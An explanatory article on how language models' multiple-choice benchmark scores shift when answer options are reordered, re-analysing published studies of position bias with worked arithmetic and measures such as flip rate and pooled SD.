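# Reordering the answers: how multiple-choice accuracy changes with option order, and what this says about a model's reliability

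## What changes when a test's answers are reordered

A multiple-choice benchmark scores language models on a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers. The score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and it rests on the assumption that the model chooses answers by their content, not their position in the list. To test this, researchers ask the same questions again with only the order of the answers changed. Many models then pick a different answer. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that moving every correct answer to first place raised the score of Meta's LLaMA-30B by 15 percentage points. Leaderboards rank models by such scores, so the order of the answers can affect which model looks better, as well as how far anyone can rely on a single answer.

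### Benchmarks, prompts and readouts

Much of the work on reordering uses MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues assembled it from practice exams and other freely available material in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Zheng and colleagues count 14,042 questions in the test set, while the original paper reports 14,079.

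By early 2024 the best models had levelled off at 86–87% on MMLU, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*. Its 12,032 questions have up to ten options each, with an average of 9.47, and 83% have all ten. GPT-4-Turbo wrote six more wrong answers for each question, and reviewers then removed any that turned out to be right.

The prompt is the text that the researcher sends to the model. An MMLU prompt starts with a line naming the subject, which may be followed by up to five solved examples, and then gives the question and its four lettered options. It ends with "Answer:", which the model has to continue. Researchers call a prompt zero-shot if it has no solved examples and five-shot if it has five.

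A readout is the rule that turns the model's output into an answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every possible next token. In the first-token readout, the researcher compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D just after "Answer:" and takes the most probable one as the model's answer, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with GPT-3. This needs only one run of the model per question, but it requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. GPT-3.5-turbo's interface returned only text, so Zheng and colleagues took the first token the model generated.

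The other main way to get a model's answer is to have it write a response, often with an instruction to reason step by step, and then search the text for a letter. For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues searched for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If both searches failed, they picked one of the options at random.

Either readout can distort a reordering test. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which the first-token readout records as A. A model that often began its replies this way would seem to prefer A under every ordering. A random fallback, by contrast, makes answers change between orderings for reasons unrelated to the order. Search rules can also extract different answers from the same text.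 In one output from *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), one rule found the intended answer, while another took the unit "C" in an option's wording as the answer.

The order of the options matters only when the prompt lists them. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) describe cloze prompting, the dominant practice until then. The model receives the question alone, and the evaluator measures how probable each answer text is as a continuation and picks the most probable one. Each answer is scored separately, so there is no order to change. Robinson and colleagues argued for a lettered list instead, because it lets the model compare the options and requires one run per question rather than one per option. With Codex, an OpenAI model with extra training on computer code, lettered prompts were more accurate than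 cloze prompts on 16 of 20 datasets, but they also made the results depend on the order of the options.

### Contents, letters and positions

Each option has a content (its text), a letter (the label in front of it) and a position (its place counted from the top). In a standard prompt the first option is always A and the second always B, so reordering moves the contents while the letters stay in place. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) used this procedure in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, and most other studies do the same. A model that keeps answering A after the contents move may favour either the letter A or the top of the list. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change which letter goes with which position, for instance by lettering the list B, D, A, C.

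An ordering is one arrangement of the options' contents under fixed letters. The canonical order is the one published with the benchmark, and an ordinary evaluation uses only this order. A question with K options has K! orderings (K factorial, or K × (K−1) × … × 1), so two options have 2 orderings, four have 24 and ten have 3,628,800. Running the whole MMLU test set in every ordering would take 337,008 prompts, and a single ten-option question from MMLU-Pro would take more than ten times as many.

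Researchers therefore often use only the K cyclic orderings, or rotations, of a question's K answers. In a rotation, every answer moves down by the same number of places, and those that drop off the bottom return to the top. With positions numbered from 0, rotation s moves the answer at position j to position (j + s) mod K. Over the K rotations, each answer appears exactly once at every position, so the correct answer appears equally often under each letter.

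Reordering does not work for some questions, because an option such as "A and B" or "none of the above" loses or changes its meaning when the other options move. Zheng and colleagues left out the MMLU questions with such options, about 3.2% of the total.

The canonical order may also help the reader. Guides for exam writers recommend listing answers in a logical or numerical sequence, and Gupta and colleagues report that more than 95% of MMLU follows one. If they are right, a random shuffle breaks up an orderly list as well as moving the correct answer, which could explain part of any drop in score. Their figure looks high, though, because two of the three questions in the sample prompt that Hendrycks and colleagues print list their numbers out of sequence, one of them as 28, 21, 40, 30.

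### One question in four orderings

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives a small example from ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. The question is about the type of energy a radiator gives off, and the correct answer, "heat", is option A in the canonical order. The model is Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, a small Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, and the letter it gives the highest probability counts as its answer.

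| Ordering | A | B | C | D | Letter chosen | Content chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | heat | light | solar | electrical | A | heat | right |
| Rotation 1 | electrical | heat | light | solar | A | electrical | wrong |
| Rotation 2 | solar | electrical | heat | light | A | solar | wrong |
| Rotation 3 | light | solar | electrical | heat | A | light | wrong |

The model picks the same letter in all four orderings, so the content it chooses changes every time. A model that chose "heat" each time would have answered A, B, C and D in turn. Ok and colleagues therefore count changes by content, and the flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes. The model is right in one of the four orderings, which is what blind guessing would achieve on average. An ordinary evaluation runs only the ordering in the first row and records a correct answer.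 If the question had originally been written in the order of rotation 1, with "heat" second, the same model would have got it wrong.

In the three rotations where "heat" was no longer option A, it received 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the probability on the four letters, and A received 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. Each pair adds up to 1, so the remaining two options received almost nothing. The model still responded to the content of the options, since "heat" kept a large share in every position. But whichever option was at A received more, even though that same option had almost no probability when it was elsewhere.

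Robinson and colleagues had noticed the same behaviour in 2022. When they listed the options as pizza, lollipop and French beans, GPT-3 gave the highest probability to A, the letter for pizza. When they reversed the list, A still had the highest probability, though it now stood for French beans. They named the missing ability multiple choice symbol binding, which means connecting each letter with the option beside it and answering based on that option's content.

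One study compared models by giving each of them 100 science questions in all 24 answer orderings and measuring the share of orderings in which the model chose its most frequent answer. GPT-2 stayed near 25%, the lowest value possible with four options. Codex and the largest InstructGPT model, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored far higher, and GPT-3 reached about half their level. In the same year, the team behind the language model Atlas worked around the problem by running the model on every rotation of each MMLU question's options and adding up the results.

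Reordering the options still changes the answers of some newer models. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that the more accurate ones changed their answers less often. They also tested three commercial OpenAI models from 2026. For two of them, reordering the options changed answers about as often as sending the identical prompt again.

### Why the order should not matter

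In human testing, test-retest reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when the same person takes it again under the same conditions. Gupta and colleagues apply this idea to models. They argue that a true expert should get the same score on every version of a test that differs only in the order of the answers. Human scores vary between sittings for mental and physical reasons unrelated to what the test measures. A model has no such biological limits, so Gupta and colleagues expect its scores to vary less than a person's, or not at all.

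The argument applies to what a test-taker knows. Someone who is guessing has no reason to choose the same content twice, so a changed answer may come from ignorance as easily as from a preference for one letter. A reordered test also differs from a strict retest, which repeats the identical prompt. When an open-weight model answers with its most probable letter, the same prompt should give the same answer each time, so a change between orderings comes from the order. Commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of what looks like an effect of order is ordinary variation.

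Option order also affects people's results slightly. Exam boards have studied this because they rearrange the options between copies of a test to prevent cheating, and they need to know that no copy is easier than another. Wang (2019), in *Does Rearranging Multiple‐Choice Item Response Options Affect Item and Test Performance?*, compared four versions of one test, each taken by about 1,200 people, and found very small differences, both on single questions and on the test as a whole.

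Hohensinn and Baghaei (2017), in *Does the position of response options in multiple-choice tests matter?*, analysed an Iranian entrance exam that 21,642 candidates sat in four differently ordered booklets. Questions became slightly harder as the correct answer moved down the list. Moving it from first to fourth place added 0.067 to a question's difficulty on their model's logarithmic scale, enough to lower a candidate's chance of answering correctly from 50% to about 48%. *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items* (2023) also found small, systematic effects in two experiments in a Chilean national test with 195,715 examinees. A five-option question was slightly easier with the correct answer at A than at E, and also easier when the most tempting wrong answer came well after the correct one.

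An option's position matters more when people have little else to go on. *Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2003) found that in single, isolated questions, test writers tend to hide the correct answer in the middle of the list and test-takers tend to look for it there, favouring the middle over the ends by up to 3 or 4 to 1. This preference does not fit well with the Iranian result, in which questions were easiest when the correct answer came first, and the direction of the effect in humans remains in dispute.

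The size of the effect in real exams is less doubtful. In the American and Iranian studies, each person saw only one version of the test, so the results show how much average performance changes, not whether an individual would change an answer. The comparable figure for a model is the change in its accuracy when the correct answers are moved. For an Iranian candidate with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, moving the correct answer from first place to last changed that chance by less than two percentage points. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues measured a difference of 27 points for LLaMA-30B.

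## How far accuracy moves under reordering

In published studies, reordering the options changes accuracy by anything from no measurable amount to more than 70 percentage points. Much of this range comes from how researchers reorder the options. Some shuffle them at random, some move every correct answer to the same letter, and some search for the ordering of each question that gives the best or worst result. The same model can look almost unaffected by random shuffling and badly unstable under the other two methods.

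### Three designs applied to the same model

In random reshuffling, the researcher puts each question's options in a new random order, so the correct answers stay spread over all the letters. In a placement test, the researcher moves every correct answer to A and runs the whole test, then does the same for B and each remaining letter. This produces one score per letter, and the placement range is the highest score minus the lowest.

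A search for the best and worst orderings uses the answer key to choose an ordering for each question separately. A question counts towards the best-ordering score if the model answers it correctly in at least one ordering, and towards the worst-ordering score only if the model answers it correctly in all of them.

A model that answers A to every question scores 25% on a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. After a random reshuffle, about a quarter of the correct answers are again at A, so it still scores about 25%; on a test of 1,000 questions, chance would typically move the score by 1.4 points. In a placement test, the same model scores 100% when the correct answers are all at A and 0% when they are all at any other letter, so its best-ordering score is 100% and its worst-ordering score is 0%.

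The table adds two more invented models that can each answer 60% of the questions from their content. On the remaining 40%, one picks an option at random every time and the other always answers A.

| Score | Always answers A | 60% from content, otherwise random | 60% from content, otherwise A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 25% | 70% | 70% |
| After a random reshuffle | 25% | 70% | 70% |
| Right both before and after the reshuffle | 6.25% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
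| All correct answers at A | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| All correct answers at B, C or D | 0% | 70% | 60% |
| Best of 24 orderings | 100% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Worst of 24 orderings | 0% | 60% | 60% |

Only the placement test separates the last two models. Random guessing also produces a wide gap between the best and worst orderings, so a wide gap doesn't prove that a model prefers any letter. A steady score under random reshuffling is equally weak evidence that a model has no letter preference.

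### Random reshuffling

Gupta and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, using five solved examples in each prompt. They randomly reshuffled the answer options twice. Their score is the share of questions that a model answered correctly both in the canonical order and in a reshuffled version, averaged over the two reshuffles. In symbols, it is the average of V₀ × Vⱼ over all questions and both reshuffles, where V₀ is 1 if the model was right in the canonical order and 0 if it was wrong, and Vⱼ is the same for reshuffle j.

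This score can never exceed the original one, because it gives no credit for questions the model first got wrong, even if the model gets them right after the reshuffle. Gemma-7B-Instruct, a small Google model, went from 51.7% to 38.0%, so on average it got 13.7% of the questions right at first and wrong after a reshuffle. It may have gained as many right answers on questions it first got wrong, which would leave its ordinary accuracy unchanged. The paper does not report ordinary accuracy for the reshuffled versions, so its figures do not establish the decrease in accuracy mentioned in its title.

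Guessing alone would produce most of these drops. Suppose a model can answer some questions and picks at random among the four options on the rest. On average, it guesses right once for every three wrong guesses, so its lucky guesses equal a third of its errors. When the options are reordered, the model guesses again, and three-quarters of its lucky guesses become wrong. The expected drop is therefore a quarter of the original error rate (1/3 × 3/4).

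| Model | Original score | Right in both versions | Drop in points | Drop expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.3% | 75.3% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 69.0% | 58.8% | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.4% | 58.0% | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 46.5% | 12.8 | 10.2 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 54.7% | 39.8% | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 51.7% | 38.0% | 13.7 | 12.1 |

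The two Llama-3 models in the table lost almost exactly what the calculation predicts. Falcon-40B-Instruct lost 3.6 points more than predicted, the largest excess among the ten models. This excess could arise without a preference for a letter. A model that can rule out two of the four options guesses right half the time, then loses half of those correct guesses under reordering, a loss equal to half its error rate.

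Gupta and colleagues single out problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics, where Gemma-7B-Instruct fell from 38.9% to 22.2% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 72.1% to 64.5%. They take such drops as a sign of serious robustness problems. By the same arithmetic, guessing would account for 15.3 of Gemma's 16.7 points and 7.0 of Llama's 7.6. The models lose more on these subjects mainly because they get more of the questions wrong to begin with.

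In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MMLU's moral scenarios fell from 31.4% to 7.1%. If all its right answers had been lucky guesses, about a quarter would have stayed right after a reshuffle, for a score of 7.9%. The low score therefore reflects the model's weakness on these questions in any order more than its sensitivity to order.

The ten models kept the same ranking under the stricter score, except that the two versions of Mixtral-8x7B, originally 0.2 points apart, swapped places.

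In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled the options of all 14,042 MMLU questions once and tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They report F1, which combines precision and recall and stays close to accuracy on a test like this one. Without solved examples, GPT-4o scored 0.83 before and after the shuffle, while GPT-4o mini fell from 0.76 to 0.73. With five examples, GPT-4o's score fell by 0.01 and GPT-4o mini's rose by 0.01.

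On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4o lost less than one point and GPT-4o mini lost two. GPT-4o mini lost three points on MMLU, but part of that drop may come from Guan and colleagues using the whole test set, including the few questions that no longer make sense when their options are reordered.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, avoided this problem by checking the questions by hand, which limited them to three subjects: college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts. When they shuffled the answer options at random, the changes in accuracy across eleven open-weight models ranged from a loss of 8.3 points to a gain of 6.0, with an average loss of about 2. Yi-6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, fell from third place to ninth.

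However, the three subjects together have only about 300 questions. On a test of that size, chance alone would typically shift accuracy by 2.5 points when the options are shuffled, even for a model that always answers A. Several of the models also started within a point of each other. Based on the printed accuracies, 43 of the 55 pairs of models kept their relative order.

### Moving every correct answer to one letter

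Accuracy changes much more in placement tests. The best-known results come from Zheng and colleagues, who tested six models on MMLU without solved examples. The table shows results for four of those models and adds each model's average across the four placements.

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% | 53.4% |
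| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% | 67.2% |

Falcon-40B-Instruct has a placement range of almost 31 points, compared with 27 for LLaMA-30B. But for all six models, the average of the four placements is within about a point of the original score. A random reshuffle puts the correct answer at each letter equally often, so it should give roughly this average. LLaMA-30B's gains at A and B, for example, largely cancel out its losses at C and D. A model's accuracy can therefore change little under random reshuffling even when its placement range is large.

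The favoured letter differs from model to model, so putting every correct answer at the same letter can change how models rank. In the canonical order GPT-3.5-turbo beat LLaMA-30B by 14 points, but with every correct answer at A it lost by 3. Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the test on all of MMLU with their eleven models. Their main result, a change of up to eight places in the ranking, covers several alterations to the test, including replacing the letters with rare symbols and hiding the list of options from the model.

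When all the correct answers were moved to B, Llama-2-7B-chat rose eight places, from tenth to second among eleven models. When they were all moved to A, Llama-2-7B rose from last place, with 41.8% in the canonical order, to first, with 66.4%, just ahead of Yi-34B, a model almost five times its size. These reversals show how sensitive the models are to answer position, but they are little evidence of how far an actual ranking is wrong, because no published leaderboard puts all its correct answers at A.

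Placement ranges also depend on details of the test other than option order. Three research groups have run a placement test on Llama-2-70B using MMLU. Zheng and colleagues found a range of 7 points, Alzahrani and colleagues found 13, and Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, found 5. The letter with the highest score was B in Zheng's test and C in the other two. For Llama-2-7B, Alzahrani's group measured a range of 43 points and Zong and Yu's group measured 29. All three groups took the most probable letter as the answer, so the most likely reason for the different results is the wording and layout of the prompts. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little when the results come from different papers.

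Later work used harder tests and had the model write out its answers. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) describes a set of robustness tests for nine open-weight models, including a test of choice order. This is a placement test, which puts the correct answer at a chosen letter instead of shuffling the options randomly. It used ten placements on MMLU-Pro, one for each letter from A to J, and four on AGIEval, a collection of questions from exams such as the SAT and the LSAT.

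On MMLU-Pro, the placement range went from 4 points for Mistral Large (123 billion parameters) to almost 14 for Qwen-2 7B. On AGIEval, most models had ranges below 8 points, but Mistral Nemo 12B scored from 35.9% to 65.1%. The MMLU-Pro ranges are not directly comparable with those from MMLU, because MMLU-Pro has ten placements and MMLU has four. A range over ten scores tends to be wider, since there are more chances of an unusually high or low one.

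Nalbandyan and colleagues use two Llama-3.1 models to argue that a single score can mislead. On MMLU-Pro, the 405-billion-parameter model scored between 70.5% and 75.3% depending on the placement, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored between 63.7% and 69.9%. They write that the two models can look nearly equal or far apart as the placement changes. However, they look nearly equal only when the larger model's worst placement is compared with the smaller model's best. The two models' ranges do not overlap on MMLU-Pro or on AGIEval (75.3–77.3% against 72.1–74.7%), so the larger model scores higher whichever placement each receives, and only the size of its lead changes.

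### Newer models, other languages and thinking mode

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran placement tests on eight more recent models. The smallest was Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, and the largest included DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For English, they used the full MMLU test set at each of the four placements. For Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, they sampled 25 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, or 1,425 questions per placement.

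The table gives the placement range in percentage points for direct prompts, which ask for the answer letter immediately, and step-by-step prompts, which add "Let's think step by step". The four columns for other languages use only step-by-step prompts. The prompts contained no solved examples, and the models' separate thinking mode was switched off.

| Model | English, direct | English, step by step | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
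|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
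| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

With a step-by-step prompt in English, every model's accuracy stayed within a range of about 5 points, compared with the 20 and 30 points common in 2023. Step-by-step answering narrowed the range for six of the eight models, left it unchanged for GPT-5.2 and widened it slightly for DeepSeek-V3.2. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that the same instruction barely reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for certain letters. The instruction seems to help more with models that are better at reasoning in writing, though no study has tested old and new models side by side.

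Adding solved examples to the prompt had less predictable effects. With a direct prompt and five examples, the range rose to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suspect the examples caused this, since their correct answers may not be spread evenly across the letters. When the five examples included written-out reasoning, six models had ranges below 4 points. GPT-5.2 had the largest range, 8.1 points, which was its worst English result, although most of the other models did best with this kind of prompt.

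The paper concludes that a larger model size substantially reduces the problem, which is true when Qwen3-1.7B is compared with the other models. Above 8 billion parameters, the English figures show no steady trend. With a direct prompt, Qwen3-235B had almost twice the range of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had five times the range of the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. Averaged over the four English prompts, the ranges of the seven larger models fall between 3.8 and 8.2 points and don't follow model size.

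High accuracy may account for part of the apparent benefit of size, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. If a model averages 95% over four placements, its accuracy in the worst one cannot be below 80%, since the other three cannot exceed 100%. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises a study in which Tamba (2026) gave four commercial models every ordering of each question. Tamba could detect an effect of position only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A narrow range on an easy test is therefore weak evidence of how much the model's accuracy would vary on a hard one.

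The results in other languages are more erratic. GPT-5.2 had a range of 20.8 points in Chinese and at most 6.0 in the other three languages. Qwen3-32B had a range of 29.5 in Arabic and below 4 elsewhere, while the larger Qwen3-235B had its smallest range, 1.3, in Arabic. With 1,425 questions per placement, a range of 3 points is about 43 questions and may be chance, but a range of 20.8 points is almost 300 questions, which is too large to be chance.

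These outliers do not appear in several models at once, as a general weakness in a language would. They could come from how one model handles one prompt. For instance, the model might write its answer in a form that the readout misses more often for some letters than for others. Whatever the cause, a model with a narrow range in English may have a wide one in another language, and only testing that language separately will show this.

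Li and colleagues claim that "thinking models" are "nearly immune" to the position of the answer. In thinking mode, a model reasons at length before it answers, which takes considerable time and computation. They tested this mode on two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and show the results as curves without printing the ranges. DeepSeek-V3.2's curves are flatter with thinking on. DeepSeek-V4 was already so steady with thinking off that thinking could hardly make it steadier, and turning it on made the model slightly less accurate overall.

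The claim therefore rests mainly on one model. The 20.8-point result for GPT-5.2 in Chinese does not contradict it, since thinking was switched off in that run, but it is evidence against the idea that the largest models no longer have the problem. Nobody has published results for GPT-5.2 on the same Chinese questions with thinking switched on, which would settle the matter for that model.

### Choosing the ordering after seeing the answer

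The largest reported changes in accuracy come from searches for the best and worst orderings. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT on five sets of questions. They call the difference between the best- and worst-ordering scores the sensitivity gap, and report in their abstract that it ranges from about 13% to 75%. Later papers often repeat these figures.

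Both ends of this span come from Logical Deduction, a set of puzzles with three options each. GPT-4 originally scored 92.3% there, and its score ranged from 84.2% to 97.3% under reordering, a gap of 13.1 points. InstructGPT originally scored 64.0% and ranged from 24.6% to 98.7%, a gap of 74.1 points. The span therefore reflects the difference between a strong model and a weak one more than it does a typical effect. GPT-4's gap was much wider on harder material. Its score on MMLU's abstract algebra questions ranged from 27% to 80%.

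The best-ordering score is the share of questions that the model gets right under at least one ordering, and the worst-ordering score is the share that it gets right under every ordering. The gap between them is the share that it gets right under some orderings and wrong under others. InstructGPT's gap of 74.1 points means that the order of the options could decide the result on about three-quarters of the puzzles. No benchmark's total score would swing this far, because its authors would have to arrange every question for or against one particular model.

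Zong and colleagues measured only the worst case, which they treated as an attack on the model. They tried one ordering after another and stopped as soon as the model gave a wrong answer. On MMLU, Llama-2-13B fell from 52.2% to 18.3% and Llama-2-7B from 40.9% to 6.2%. GPT-3.5-turbo, the most robust of the eleven models they tested on MMLU, fell from 64.8% to 40.4%. Even when they cut the questions down to two options, which can be ordered only two ways, GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 79.3% to 50.8%.

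A question counts towards the worst-ordering score only if the model answers it correctly in all 24 orderings of its four options. Someone guessing afresh each time would almost never manage that, so the chance baseline is practically zero, and every model in the study beat it. The paper wrongly uses 25%, the chance of guessing right once, when it stresses that most models fell below random chance. With two options, a guesser has to be right twice, so the baseline is 25%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's 50.8% is well above it.

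Zong and colleagues also ran several designs on the same models and the same questions, which allows a direct comparison.

| Model | Original order | Lowest and highest placement | Right in all 4 rotations | Right in all 24 orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.8% | 56.6–73.8% | 58.2% | 40.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.7% | 62.4–67.5% | 48.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 52.2% | 36.2–59.1% | 35.8% | 18.3% |
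| Llama-2-7B | 40.9% | 30.7–60.0% | 27.3% | 6.2% |

Llama-2-70B has the smallest range of the four models in the placement test, at 5 points, but its score halves when a question counts only if the model answers it correctly in every ordering. GPT-3.5-turbo has a placement range more than three times as wide but loses less under the stricter scoring, so which of the two is more sensitive to order depends on the measure.

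In the last two columns, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every ordering, and each model scores 15 to 21 points lower with 24 orderings than with 4. The data contain errors. For another model, MPT-7B, the paper gives 2.4% for the four rotations and 3.5% for all 24 orderings, which is impossible if the 24 include the rotations.

Zong and colleagues conclude that a preference for certain positions cannot explain their results, because the worst-case score is well below the placement scores. Llama-2-7B scored above 25% at every placement of the correct answer but only 6.2% in the worst case. But a placement test moves only the correct answer and keeps the wrong ones in their original sequence, so the most tempting wrong answer lands on the letter the model prefers in only some of the questions. A search through all 24 orderings includes one that puts it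 there for every question. A model with one fixed preference could therefore score tolerably at each placement and much worse in the search.

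## What variation across orderings says about reliance on position

A reordering test records which option a model chose for every question in every ordering, but an accuracy score reflects only a small part of that record. Two models can have equally steady scores even though one changes its answers to most questions and the other to very few. Other statistics capture the difference by counting how often answers change or measuring whether the changing answers are concentrated on particular letters.

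### Why a steady score proves little

Suppose a researcher shuffles the options of each question separately. Let pᵢ be the share of all orderings in which the model answers question i correctly. After a random shuffle, the question adds one right answer with probability pᵢ and none otherwise, and the variance of that outcome is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The shuffles are independent, so the variances of the N questions add up. Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by N, which divides the variance by N²:

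Variance of accuracy = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N²

A question contributes nothing if the model gets it right in every ordering or in none, and contributes the most, 0.25, if the model gets it right in exactly half.

The full MMLU test set has 14,042 questions. Suppose a model answers 40% of them correctly in half of their orderings, and order doesn't affect the other 60%. The variance of the number of correct answers is then 5,617 × 0.25, or about 1,404, and the standard deviation of accuracy is √1,404 / 14,042, or 0.27 percentage points. The scores from two separate shuffles would typically differ by about 0.4 points. Yet about 20% of the test, or 2,800 questions, would switch between right and wrong, because each order-sensitive question has an even chance of switching. The score changes little because almost as many questions switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

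The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of N, while the share of questions that switch stays the same, so the switching is harder to see in the score on a longer test. Even a model that got every MMLU question right in exactly half of its orderings would have a standard deviation of only 0.42 points. GPT-4o's score did not change when Guan and colleagues shuffled MMLU, which is what the formula predicts for almost any model. GPT-4o mini lost about three points in the same test, which is too much to be chance and must have a systematic cause.

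A placement test avoids much of this cancellation, because a preference for the letter that holds the correct answers raises accuracy on many questions at once. But gains and losses on individual questions can still cancel within each placement score. In tests by Zong and colleagues, Llama-2-70B's accuracy varied by only 5 points between placements, but its scores for the original order and for all four rotations imply that it answered at least 16.5% of the questions correctly in the original order and incorrectly in at least one rotation.

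### Four statistics and what they need

The flip rate is the share of questions for which reordering the options changes the content of the answer the model chooses. Researchers can compute it without knowing the correct answers, because a change from one wrong answer to another also counts.

The pooled selection-rate standard deviation, or pooled SD, measures whether answers gather on certain letters. The researcher pools the answers to all questions in all orderings and finds the share f(r) that falls on each letter r. With K options, an even spread would put 1/K on each letter, and the pooled SD measures the departure from that:

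Pooled SD = √[ (1/K) Σ (f(r) − 1/K)² ]

The standard deviation of the letters' shares of a model's answers is 0 when every letter receives the same share. With four options, it reaches its maximum of 0.433 when the model gives the same letter every time. It can be calculated without knowing which answers are correct.

Zheng and colleagues made a similar count on samples of 1,000 MMLU questions in which each letter was correct 250 times. LLaMA-30B chose A for 34.6% of the questions, B for 27.3%, C for 22.3% and D for 15.8%, a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points. They decided against letter counts as a general measure because correct answers aren't always spread evenly across the letters in a benchmark. If C is correct more often than the other letters, even a perfect model will choose it more often.

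Another measure, RStd, is the standard deviation of a model's recall across the answer letters. The recall for a letter is the share of questions the model gets right among those whose correct answer is at that letter. Calculating RStd therefore requires the correct answers.

In its original form, RStd uses only the canonical order. This creates a different problem, because the questions with their correct answer at A differ from those with it at D, and one group may be harder. In one test in *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026), a model scored each option separately from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, so position could not affect the result. GPT-4.1 mini still had an RStd of 3.2 percentage points on MMLU.

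GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was 77.4% on questions with the correct answer at D, compared with 83.5% to 86.6% at the other letters. Part of this gap comes from options such as "all of the above", which a model can't judge without seeing the other options. Such an option was the correct answer in 41 questions, and it was at D in 37 of them. Without these questions, accuracy at D was 82.6%.

Running all K rotations removes the problem, because every question then counts once towards the recall of every letter. Ok and colleagues call this version balanced RStd. It equals the standard deviation of the K scores from a placement test. Calculated from the scores Zheng and colleagues report, it is 9.7 points for LLaMA-30B and 2.8 for Llama-2-70B. The placement range is calculated from the same scores, so it also requires the correct answers.

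### Splitting the pooled SD into two factors

Ok and colleagues proved that, over the K rotations, the pooled SD equals the flip rate multiplied by what they call the positional skew.

A question is stable if the model chooses the same content in every rotation of its K options. That content appears once at each letter, so the model chooses each letter once. Every stable question therefore splits its answers equally, 1/K to each letter, whether the model is right or wrong, and only questions where the chosen content changes between rotations can make the pooled shares uneven.

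Let FL be the flip rate and g(r) the share of the flipping questions' answers that falls on letter r. The pooled share is the average over both groups of questions, weighted by their size:

f(r) = (1 − FL) × 1/K + FL × g(r)

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = FL × (g(r) − 1/K)

Every letter's departure from an even share is thus the flipping questions' departure, scaled down by the flip rate. Taking the standard deviation across letters gives the identity:

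Pooled SD = flip rate × positional skew

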